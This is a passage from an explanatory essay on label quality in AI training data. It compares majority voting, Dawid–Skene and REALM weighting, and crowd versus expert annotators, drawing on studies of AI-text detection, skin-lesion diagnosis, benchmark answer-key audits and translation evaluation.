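Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, which labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority label was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

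In Kohli's data, human annotators' errors were correlated, but less so than the models'. Each reference label was the majority vote of 100 people, and readers often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

A crowd that is mostly wrong may still contain a few people who know the right answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes a method by Prelec and colleagues for identifying that answer, using the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Each person answers and also predicts how others will answer. People who wrongly say yes expect most others to say yes. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect the same, because they know the mistake is common. If 35% say no when the average prediction was 15%, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method chooses it. In a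 large enough crowd, this can recover the right answer against the majority. However, some members must know the answer and anticipate the mistake, so the method would not help with a drug interaction that nobody in the crowd has heard of.

### Learning who is reliable from the labels alone

Weighting votes by accuracy requires knowing each annotator's accuracy, and projects often have no correct labels to measure it against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the accuracies and the correct labels together. The method is now a standard tool for crowdsourced data, but the original data came from experts. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe the data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*: five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale.

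The method works as follows.

1. Make a first guess at each item's label from the votes. If two of three annotators call a reply unsafe, give "unsafe" a probability of two thirds.
2. Treat these guesses as true and estimate how common each label is. Then draw up a confusion table for each annotator, which shows how often that person gives each label to items of each true class.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities for every item. For each possible true label, multiply how common it is by the probability that each annotator would have voted as they did if it were correct. Then divide by the total for all the possible labels.
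4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe. Ana calls 90% of unsafe replies unsafe and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Ben and Cara each catch 60% of unsafe replies and raise false alarms on 30% of safe ones. Ana calls a new reply unsafe, while Ben and Cara call it safe. Multiplying the share of replies in each class by the probability of each annotator's label gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288 for "unsafe" and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196 for "safe". The probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60%, so Ana's label outweighs the other two. A confusion table can also represent a habit such as strictness, where an annotator often calls safe replies unsafe but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

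Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why the method needs at least three annotators. When there are two possible labels, each annotator has two unknown error rates, and how common the labels are is also unknown. Two annotators therefore leave five unknowns, but their votes can combine in only four patterns, whose frequencies provide three independent values. Three annotators leave seven unknowns and provide seven independent values.

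Longer label lists require much more data, because the number of unknowns per annotator grows with the square of the number of labels, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out. With the five anaesthetists using a four-point scale, the model had to estimate 60 error rates from 45 patients. Pullin and colleagues note that in such cases the procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable.

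According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene method is that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is given. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption, and it can't be detected from the votes alone. On the harder items in the earlier example, 80% of non-experts choose the wrong label. With two possible labels, those votes look the same as votes on an easy item for which that label is correct. The method would therefore estimate that each non-expert is right 80% of the time, when the real figure is 68%, and would confidently report the wrong labels for the harder items.

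Adding an expert may not help. Suppose an expert who is right 85% of the time on both easier and harder items joins a large crowd with this blind spot. The expert agrees with the crowd's consensus on 85% of the easier items and 15% of the harder ones, or 71% overall. The method would rate the expert at 71%, below every non-expert, and give the expert's votes less weight than theirs.

### Learning reliability while training a model

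Dawid–Skene produces one label per item, and developers then train a model on those labels. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, combine the two stages by learning one reliability value per annotator while training a language model. If K is the number of possible labels and β is an annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1, the probability that this annotator gives label y is

β × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − β) / K.

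The formula treats each label as a mixture of the model's own answer and a random guess. Suppose there are four possible labels and the model gives only a 5% probability to the one an annotator chose. If β is 1, training moves the model strongly toward that label. If β is 0.1, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.225, so nearly all of the probability comes from guessing and the label has about 2% of the effect it would have if β were 1. Training adjusts the model and the reliability values together, so annotators gain or lose influence depending on how well their labels fit the patterns the model finds in everyone's data.

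This also works when each item has only one label, where majority voting and Dawid–Skene have nothing to combine. On Wikipedia comments labelled as personal attacks or not, a model trained on one label per comment reached 84.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 92.4% with REALM. The next table shows results for a model of the same size when the researchers kept every annotator's label.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
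|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxicity | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions (GoEmotions) | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

For the toxicity data, taking a majority vote before training was worse than training on all the conflicting labels. REALM was the best method in all 12 comparisons on the first three datasets, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. But the researchers had chosen annotators from the two extremes. For personal attacks, they combined the 150 crowdworkers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. REALM would probably help less with a typical group of annotators. On GoEmotions, where the trained annotators were of similar quality, it made almost no difference.

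Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated three annotators on five sets of multiple-choice questions. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. Some of the largest gains came when some annotators were wrong far more often than real annotators usually are. In one such case, on a set of two-option questions, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, when guessing would give 50%. The largest model scored 26% with ordinary training and 76% with REALM.

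REALM has several weaknesses.

- With two possible labels, the model's answer and a random guess are hard to tell apart. REALM gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a reliability of only 0.28 on the two-option questions, although it still ranked the annotators correctly.
- Each annotator has one value for a whole task, so a psychiatrist who is excellent on antidepressants and average on everything else gets a single score in between. A version for several tasks learns one value per task, but somebody has to define the tasks first.
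- It needs a fixed list of labels, so it cannot weigh annotators who write replies or rubrics.
- The largest model in the experiments had 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Shared errors are probably a more serious problem. The researchers did test what they call systematic noise, and REALM's average advantage shrank, but in that simulation each annotator had a separate fixed pattern of mistakes. A blind spot is a mistake that most annotators have in common. The model would learn it from them, and the one pharmacist who disagreed would look unreliable. (The simulation also seems to have a flaw. On questions with two or three options, the rule for generating one annotator's wrong answers produces the right answer. All seven of REALM's losses on the medical questions, which had three options, came under this kind of noise, so they say little about how it handles medicine.)

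### Scoring people against a flawed reference

To find out how accurate experts and crowdworkers really are, researchers compare them with reference labels, which contain mistakes of their own. Suppose that there are two possible labels, an annotator is right with probability a and the reference is right with probability r. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so the annotator's score is

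s = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r).

An annotator who is right 95% of the time, scored against a reference that is right 90% of the time, scores 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%. A perfect annotator scores 90%. If 30% of a dataset's labels are wrong, the highest estimate for GoEmotions, a perfect annotator would score 70%.

Independent errors also make the gaps between annotators look smaller. Against the same 90% reference, an annotator who is right 80% of the time scores 74%, so a real gap of 15 points from the first annotator shrinks to 12. The ranking stays the same, and anyone who knows the reference's accuracy r can calculate an annotator's true accuracy a from their score s, using a = (s + r − 1) / (2r − 1).

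Shared errors can reverse the ranking. An annotator who is right 90% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference scores 100%, while the better annotator scores 86%. This could easily happen when comparing experts with crowdworkers. If crowdworkers made the reference, other crowdworkers will match its mistakes and experts will lose points for correcting them. If a senior doctor made it, doctors who trained in the same tradition will have the advantage. Walter and Irwig warn against treating a senior clinician as infallible, because that clinician's errors then count against everyone else.

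Scoring annotators against their own majority vote can also understate their errors. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Measured against their majority vote, the radiologists missed 14%, 25% and 16% of cases. A model of the Dawid–Skene type estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%. The majority-based rates were lower partly because each radiologist's own vote helped determine the majority. The model's estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, and would still be too low if the radiologists tended to miss the same cases.

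The second radiologist looked worst by both methods. He may have been less accurate or used different criteria, or the other two may have shared errors that made him look worse. Walter and Irwig consider shared errors likely among clinicians with similar training. We cannot tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

### Whether there is one true label

All of these calculations assume that each item has a single correct label. This is reasonable for many questions. For example, whether an antidepressant needs a prescription in a given country has one correct answer, even if every annotator gets it wrong. Other questions may have several defensible answers. Inel, Draws and Aroyo, in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, argue that a majority vote can then discard correct answers that only a few annotators gave. Pullin and colleagues describe their software as estimating the true class only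 to the extent that one exists.

Collecting many votes per item can partly test the assumption that every item has one correct label and that people are equally likely to choose it on every item. If that chance were 70%, about 95% of items with 100 votes would have between 61 and 79 votes for the correct label, and an even split would be extremely rare. Yet in the sentence data that Kohli used, with 100 human labels per item, disagreement ranges from none to an almost even three-way split. So people's chance of choosing the majority label clearly varies from item to item. This does not prove that the divisive items lack a correct label, because a hard question with one right answer can also split a crowd.

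Having the same annotators rate the same items again can help separate random error from consistent disagreement. One of Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists rated every patient three times, several weeks apart. If an annotator's answers change between sessions, at least some of the disagreement is random error. If two annotators each stick to opposite answers, they may be applying different standards, or one of them may be making a systematic error. Their reasons would help distinguish these cases, as would a later outcome, such as whether patients who followed the advice came to harm.

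Suppose 60% of qualified annotators would prefer the postpartum reply that names antidepressants and 40% would prefer the more cautious one. With 101 voters, the majority picks the antidepressant reply about 98% of the time. Under the formula for q, the majority label would be almost certainly correct, but the vote has only identified the more common preference. A descriptive project would keep the 60–40 split as its finding. Dawid–Skene and REALM would instead tend to rate the cautious annotators as less reliable, even if they knew just as much about the drugs and differed only in how they weighed the risk.

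## Experiments in which the right answer is known

If a researcher has a chatbot write half the articles in a set, the researcher knows which ones it wrote, regardless of what readers think. Experts then can't score well merely by sharing the opinions of the person who wrote the answer key. Few annotation tasks have such a clear reference, but those that do give the cleanest test of whether expertise makes labels more accurate.

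### Who can recognize a chatbot's writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, such as National Geographic and The New York Times, and had a chatbot write a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle, so the origin of every article was known. Readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They earned $2 per article and received no training or feedback on their mistakes. All of them described themselves as native English speakers, which rules out a common difference between experts and non-experts.

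The first batch had 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the first five readers either never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. On average, these four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth reader, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth reader's. On this batch, these five frequent users were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 52% for the other four readers.

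Only the frequent users went on to the remaining four batches. These contained articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and articles by o1-pro when it was told to avoid the clues the readers relied on most. The next table shows the frequent users' total mistakes over all 300 articles.

| Frequent user | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles flagged (of 150) | Error rate |
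|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 61 | 3 | 21.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 0 | 0.3% |

If five people with these error rates made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong on about one or two articles in 300, and it was wrong on one. The readers' explanations suggest that their mistakes were unrelated because they relied on different clues. Reader 1 noticed the names that chatbots give to invented people (most of the GPT-4o and Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah), reader 4 looked at how the article flowed, and reader 5 looked at whether the quotations sounded like speech.

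The infrequent users shared misconceptions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas frequent users looked for particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also expected people to write more grammatically than chatbots, when the reverse is true. With each voter only 52% accurate, a majority vote would need several hundred voters with independent errors to be right 90% of the time, and with shared misconceptions even that many might fail. The infrequent users also didn't know that they were guessing. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, against 4.4 for the frequent users, so a project that chose annotators by their stated confidence could hardly have told the groups apart.

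Nobody had taught the frequent users to detect AI text, but they had long practice with it, which seems to have mattered a great deal. However, they used chatbots for work such as editing and copywriting, so part of their advantage may come from being careful readers. The two explanations are hard to separate because there were only nine people, and none were randomly assigned to use chatbots.

Their skill was also narrower than the majority vote suggests. Reader 3 caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, then five of the 30 by o1-pro, then none in the final batch, having learned to treat slang and contractions as signs of human writing. Reader 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, mistook nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch for AI writing. Three other readers who were new to Claude made few mistakes. The chatbots in the study date from 2024,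 so these error rates may not hold for current ones.

Much of the skill was also hard to write down. The researchers paid the frequent users to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. With the guidebook, the model caught 76% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, compared with 71% and 7% without it. The test was slightly biased against the guidebook, because the final batch of articles came from a model told to evade it. Still, the readers, voting together, caught every article in that batch.

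### A dermatologist and a medical student

Medicine rarely has a record of the right answer as good as authorship. For skin lesions, the nearest equivalent is the laboratory report on surgically removed tissue. Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses*, selected 302 lesions with such reports from an Italian university's collection. A dermatologist with 25 years' experience and a medical student with three months' informal training examined magnified photographs of each lesion without seeing the reports. Each judged whether the lesion was benign or malignant and which type it was.

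| | Dermatologist | Medical student |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions called malignant | 73 of 78 | 74 of 78 |
| Benign lesions called benign | 70 of 213 | 61 of 213 |
| Melanomas identified as melanoma | 51 of 54 | 42 of 54 |
| Basal cell carcinomas identified as such | 17 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

The dermatologist's experience mattered more for identifying melanomas than for separating benign lesions from malignant ones. On the benign-or-malignant question, the dermatologist was right on 143 lesions and the student on 135. But the student failed to identify 12 of the 54 melanomas, the most dangerous type in the set, while the dermatologist missed three. A developer might have done nearly as well with the student's labels when training a model to flag lesions for biopsy, but would not have when training one to recognize melanoma.

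Both readers called most of the benign lesions malignant. Calling every lesion benign would have been more accurate, with 213 right, but would have missed every cancer. The selection of lesions helps to explain these poor scores. Surgeons had removed all of them because a doctor suspected something serious. Harmless moles that a dermatologist would dismiss at a glance never reach the laboratory, so a study like this one cannot include them, even though they make up much of what an annotator would see in practice. An image-recognition model matched the dermatologist on malignant lesions and correctly identified 150 of the benign ones, so the photographs contained more information than either reader used.

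With one reader on each side, the study compares two people more than two levels of training, and the student was hardly a layperson.

Centaur Labs, a company that sells medical labels, ran a larger test as a two-week contest on a phone app, in which 315 people sorted images of skin lesions into seven types. More than half were medical students, but about 65% of participants had no experience in dermatology. Three quarters of the images were practice items that showed the correct label after each answer, so participants learned as they went. On the 1,511 test images, a single answer was right 57% of the time. The most common answer among eight people was right 75% of the time, matching the average for individual dermatologists in an earlier study that used the same image collection. With all the answers, about 24 per image, accuracy rose to 78%.

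Tripling the votes therefore raised accuracy by only about three points, which fits the earlier calculations on shared errors. One common error was mistaking ordinary moles for melanoma. Choosing participants by their scores on practice items achieved similar accuracy with fewer votes. The best scorer for each image was right 78% of the time, as often as the full crowd, and a vote of the best seven was right 80% of the time. Relying on one person worked less well for rare types, though. When each of the seven types counted equally, the best scorer's accuracy fell to 69%, while the crowd's stayed at 78%.

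The dermatologists worked alone, and a vote among several of them would probably have done better too, so this result doesn't show that eight amateurs are as good as a group of dermatologists. The reference labels also came partly from specialists. A laboratory had examined every malignant lesion, but experts had labeled some of the benign ones by looking at them and reaching a consensus.

A laboratory report is a pathologist's interpretation of a slide, and pathologists can disagree about melanoma. For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, researchers invited 18 outside specialists to reread slides from 800 lesions, and eight finished the whole set. The report is still a good, though imperfect, standard for testing dermatologists, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself, which is better evidence than a photograph.

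### Questions that outsiders cannot look up

People who lack training can often search the web, so a comparison of experts with non-experts should perhaps let them. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023, was tested this way. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results. Specialists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time. Skilled people from outside the field chose it 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access.

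Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers, while the outsiders knew about 12%, even after half an hour of searching. However, specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", so GPQA measures the advantage of training where it is likely to be largest. The gap would be much smaller on a question such as whether a common antidepressant needs a prescription, because anyone can look that up.

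GPQA's answer key is also less independent than authorship or a biopsy, because it records what each question's author believed. The specialists' 65% accuracy therefore reflects both their own mistakes and the author's. Their accuracy rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they identified in retrospect.

Checking the answer key requires more specialists. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical search for wrong labels in popular tests, treats all GPQA answers as correct because non-experts cannot reliably settle disputes about them. Its method still flagged six of 165 GPQA questions as suspicious. On such questions, weak models answered almost at random and strong models converged on an option marked wrong in the key. This may happen because the key is mistaken or, equally, because the question writer included a tempting wrong option, as writers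 of hard questions try to do. Model answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Developers often use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which keeps 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This selection guarantees the specialists a perfect score, so Diamond cannot be used to measure the gap between the groups, but it can show how well double-checking works. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts reviewed the subset, and the researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. On several of the seven, one of the original specialists had given the expected answer but expressed doubt about it. So a few answers to factual questions can remain in dispute even when the question writer and two independent specialists agree on them.

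### How often experts write wrong answers

Error rates are much higher in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used human and AI reviewers to check the biology and chemistry answers against published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Published papers can also be wrong, so some of those answers may be correct.

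These numbers partly reflect how the questions were reviewed and selected, so they do not mean that specialists are wrong about a fifth of what they say in their own field. The organizers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They also kept a question only if AI models failed it, which tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong key. If models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 of them survive. Models rarely give the same wrong answer as a mistaken author, so perhaps 45 of the 50 bad questions survive. The filter alone raises the error rate from 5% to 19%, and better models would raise it further.

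Ordinary exams, which nobody filters in this way, seem to have more accurate answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams by reviewing every question for which almost no model chose the keyed answer. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The check would have missed a wrong key that several models agreed with, so the true number could be higher.

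*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists reviewed each question, the team compared the key with answers from several AI models, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that did not pass unchanged did not all have wrong answers, since the revisions also covered faulty notation and badly argued solutions. Among that 73%, the reviewers judged the final answer wrong in about 37% of the mathematics questions and 38% of those in biology and medicine.

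On text questions whose wording or answer changed, models' scores rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. But the reviewers had used models' answers to help find errors and propose repairs, which could have shifted the new key toward answers that models tend to give. The auditors work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen, one of the model families they tested.

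One of the auditors' corrections shows that whether an answer is wrong can depend on how the question is read. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. It asked what share of drafts to expect the main model to accept if the same model is used for both roles. The question's author had answered slightly less than all, because a chip may round numbers differently in the two roles. The auditors changed this to exactly all, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has watched the system run might reasonably prefer the author's answer, and the wording could have been clearer about whether the question concerned theory or practice.

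None of these audits had non-experts write the same questions, so they don't measure how large an expert's advantage is. They do show that one specialist's answer to a hard question can easily be wrong, even when other specialists can find the right one.

### Why few interpretive tasks have a known answer

Deciding whether a chatbot wrote an article is an interpretive task because readers have to weigh tone, vocabulary and originality. Researchers can still mark the judgement right or wrong because there is a record of who or what wrote the article. Similarly, a doctor who predicts a laboratory result from a photograph has to interpret the image, but researchers can check the prediction against the actual result.

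Most of the judgements that chatbot developers now pay for have no such record. Nobody can look up which of the two postpartum replies is better. There is also no hidden fact about how empathetic a reply is, or where harsh language becomes hateful, so comparisons on those tasks have to use somebody's judgement as the standard.

Safety is an intermediate case. Bad advice has consequences, which researchers could in principle measure by following two groups of patients who received different replies. In practice, serious harm is rare, so the groups would have to be very large, and no ethics board would let researchers send patients a reply that a psychiatrist thinks is dangerous. Outcomes also depend on what patients do after reading a reply, which annotators can't see. A patient might ignore bad advice or misunderstand good advice.

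Even questions that seem physical can lack an independent answer. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, three anaesthesiologists sorted images of a nerve block, an injection that numbs part of the chest, in heart surgery patients. The general anaesthetic and the surgery interfered with the natural check, which is to test which areas of skin have gone numb. A more senior colleague therefore set the reference after looking at the same images and the other three doctors' answers. A score against that reference partly measures agreement with those four people.

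The audit of Humanity's Last Exam had the same limit. Zhai's team could usually decide whether a disputed answer was right in mathematics, but roughly two thirds to three quarters of the disputed answers in physics, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences remained uncertain. This is partly because the team classed questions as uncertain when their field had no reliable way to check them, but developers most need annotators' judgement in such fields.

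Developers can partly address this by mixing items with known answers into an interpretive task. Before hiring people to grade medical replies, for example, a company could test whether they notice a wrong dose or a missing drug interaction. Pharmacists would probably pass more often than crowdworkers, and the company would learn who has the knowledge the job requires. The test would not cover the parts of the job that have no known answer.

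## Experiments in which experts set the standard

When a task has no known answer, researchers usually take experts' labels as the reference and score other people by how closely their labels match. This measures agreement with experts, which is the same as accuracy only if the experts are right. If the experts being compared also supplied the reference, they score 100% by definition. Better studies score each expert against other experts, so that a crowd can score higher than an expert.

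### Four crowdworkers for one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made the best-known case for crowd annotation. They chose five language tasks that already had published reference labels and bought ten new labels per item on Mechanical Turk. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

The most interpretive task was rating the emotion in 100 news headlines. Workers scored each headline from 0 to 100 for six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive it was. Six experts had already scored the same headlines this way. The table shows how strongly different raters' scores correlated with the experts' average. For each expert, that average includes only the other five.

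| Rating | One expert | One crowdworker | Average of ten crowdworkers | Crowdworkers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | more than 10 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Negative or positive | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 5 |
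| All seven | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 4 |

A single expert was better than a single crowdworker on every rating, but on average four crowdworkers were enough to match one expert. Averaging the crowdworkers' scores removes much of their random error, while a lone expert's error remains. Averaging would help experts too, so four experts would also beat one. The result therefore helps buyers judge what they get for their money, but it is poor evidence of how much each person understands.

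Crowds also did well on the other tasks. Their average ratings of how similar two words are correlated at 0.95 with published ratings, about the same as in an earlier replication. Their majority vote matched the reference answer on 94% of questions about which of two events came first and on 90% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96%. Snow and colleagues then used expert-labelled items to learn how each worker tended to answer and weighted the votes accordingly, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points on the sentence task and three on the event task.

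The last task was to decide whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The crowd's answer differed from the reference label on one of 177 examples, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The reference label was "head of a company". Nine of the ten workers disagreed with it, and their correct answer counted as a mistake until the researchers checked the example.

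Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion in headlines. It gave each word the average score of the training headlines that contained it, then averaged the scores of the words in a new headline. They trained it on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. Its predictions correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.12 when trained on one expert's labels, 0.14 with one crowd label per headline, and 0.19 with ten. Snow and colleagues suggest that one expert's quirks affect the whole training set, whereas even a single set of crowd labels comes from several people whose quirks partly cancel. That is plausible, but the program predicted so poorly that I would not rely much on these small differences.

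Borin, in *All that glitters* (2022), raises a more basic problem. The original descriptions of these datasets show that some of the "experts" were not very expert. Undergraduates who were native speakers of English rated word similarity, linguistics students labeled word senses, and 45 computer science students worked on the collection behind the event task. The people who labeled the headlines are described only as "annotators". So the experiment mostly compared many low-paid readers with a few more practiced ones, and it has little bearing on whether crowds can replace pharmacists.

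Borin argues that "annotation" covers two different activities. Analyzing grammar takes training, much as diagnosis does, while ordinary speakers can judge how a text comes across. The distinction isn't always clear. Borin considers identifying word senses expert work, yet crowd workers made no real mistakes with "president", probably because its three senses are easy to tell apart.

### When medical knowledge gets in the way

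Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, tested crowds on a task that seems to need medical training. They took 975 sentences from medical abstracts, each with two marked terms, such as a drug and a disease. For each sentence, one medical student who had just taken the US licensing exam decided whether it expressed a particular relation between the terms, such as "treats" or "causes". Fifteen crowdworkers per sentence chose from a list of 12 relations, with options for "other" and "none".

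Their method, CrowdTruth, treats a split vote as a sign that the sentence may be ambiguous. Each relation gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squared votes for every option).

For one sentence, workers cast seven votes for "diagnoses", three for "treats", three for "associated with", one for "prevents" and one for "other". The squares of these counts add up to 69, so "diagnoses" scores 7 / √69 = 0.84 and "treats" scores 0.36. Researchers can use the scores as weights in training, or count a relation as present if its score is above a chosen cut-off.

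With the best cut-offs, the crowd's labels had an F1 of 0.91 for "causes" and 0.97 for "treats", compared with 0.84 and 0.91 for the medical students' labels. Only the difference for "treats" was statistically significant. Models trained on the two sets of labels performed almost equally well. On "causes", the F1 was 0.642 with the crowd's labels and 0.638 with the students', and on "treats" it was 0.854 and 0.832. A model trained on one crowdworker's label per sentence did much worse on "causes", with an F1 of 0.483. Quality stopped improving noticeably after about ten workers.

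The comparison favored the crowd in several ways. The researchers counted a label as correct when the crowd and the student agreed, and decided the other cases themselves, although they had invented the crowd method and were not doctors. They dropped 47 cases they could not decide, and they compared only one student with 15 workers. Dumitrache and colleagues accept that several experts per sentence would have been a better test. The crowd was still cheaper. They report that it cost two thirds as much as the student, but the prices they give, $0.66 and $2.00 per sentence, work out to one third.

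The students and the crowdworkers made different kinds of mistakes. One sentence said that somebody was the first to describe the relation between hemophilia and a joint disease. The student marked it as saying that hemophilia causes the joint disease, which is true but not stated in the sentence. Crowdworkers were more likely to notice a relation and attach it to the wrong terms. Given "Influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics", some marked "treats" between antivirals and antibiotics. Fifteen people seldom all make that mistake, so it is easier to remove by voting than the students' mistake, which other students could repeat because they would know the same fact.

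In a follow-up, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) also applied the method to tweets, news and sounds, and reported better labels than majority voting gave. In their illustration, ten people describe a recording in their own words, and five write "animal" while three write "dog barking". A majority vote keeps only "animal", but CrowdTruth also keeps the more informative "dog barking", with a lower score. Because the reference labels combined expert and crowd judgements, the study is better evidence about how to combine votes than about whether crowds equal experts.

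### Ranking translations and labelling hate speech

The evidence from translation is less favorable to crowdworkers. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-examined the results of a 2020 competition for translation software. They had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations from 0 to 6, with the whole document in view. Each language pair had ten entries, including some by human translators.

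Professionals and crowd workers ranked the English-to-German entries in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but for Chinese to English the correlation was only 0.34. There, professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while crowd workers ranked them second and seventh. Crowd workers gave first place to a program that professionals ranked seventh.

Part of the reason is that the Chinese entries were close in quality. The crowd's average scores ran only from 4.83 to 5.11, so tiny differences decided the order. Each sentence also received only one crowd rating, against three from professionals, and more crowd ratings might have produced a steadier ranking. But more ratings would not remove a preference that crowd raters share. Freitag and colleagues included a German translation that linguists had reworded to be less literal. Professionals ranked it above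 every program, but the crowd ranked two programs above it, apparently because a literal translation is easier to check.

A separate group of professionals marked individual errors instead of giving an overall score. A major error counted for five points and most minor errors for one. The two standard human translations into German averaged 0.75 and 0.91 error points per segment, and the best program averaged 2.02. The crowd scored the same three 5.31, 5.20 and 5.11 out of 6. Researchers who relied on the crowd could have concluded that machines had caught up, although professionals still saw a large difference.

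Machine translation has improved since, and professionals no longer always prefer human work. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), experts marked errors in translations of texts from 33 companies, and the companies' official translations ranked last of five, behind output from language models. This result makes Freitag and colleagues' finding about machines out of date, but it doesn't weaken their finding about crowds, because it also came from experts marking errors. Other studies have adopted Freitag and colleagues' marking scheme, including *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025).

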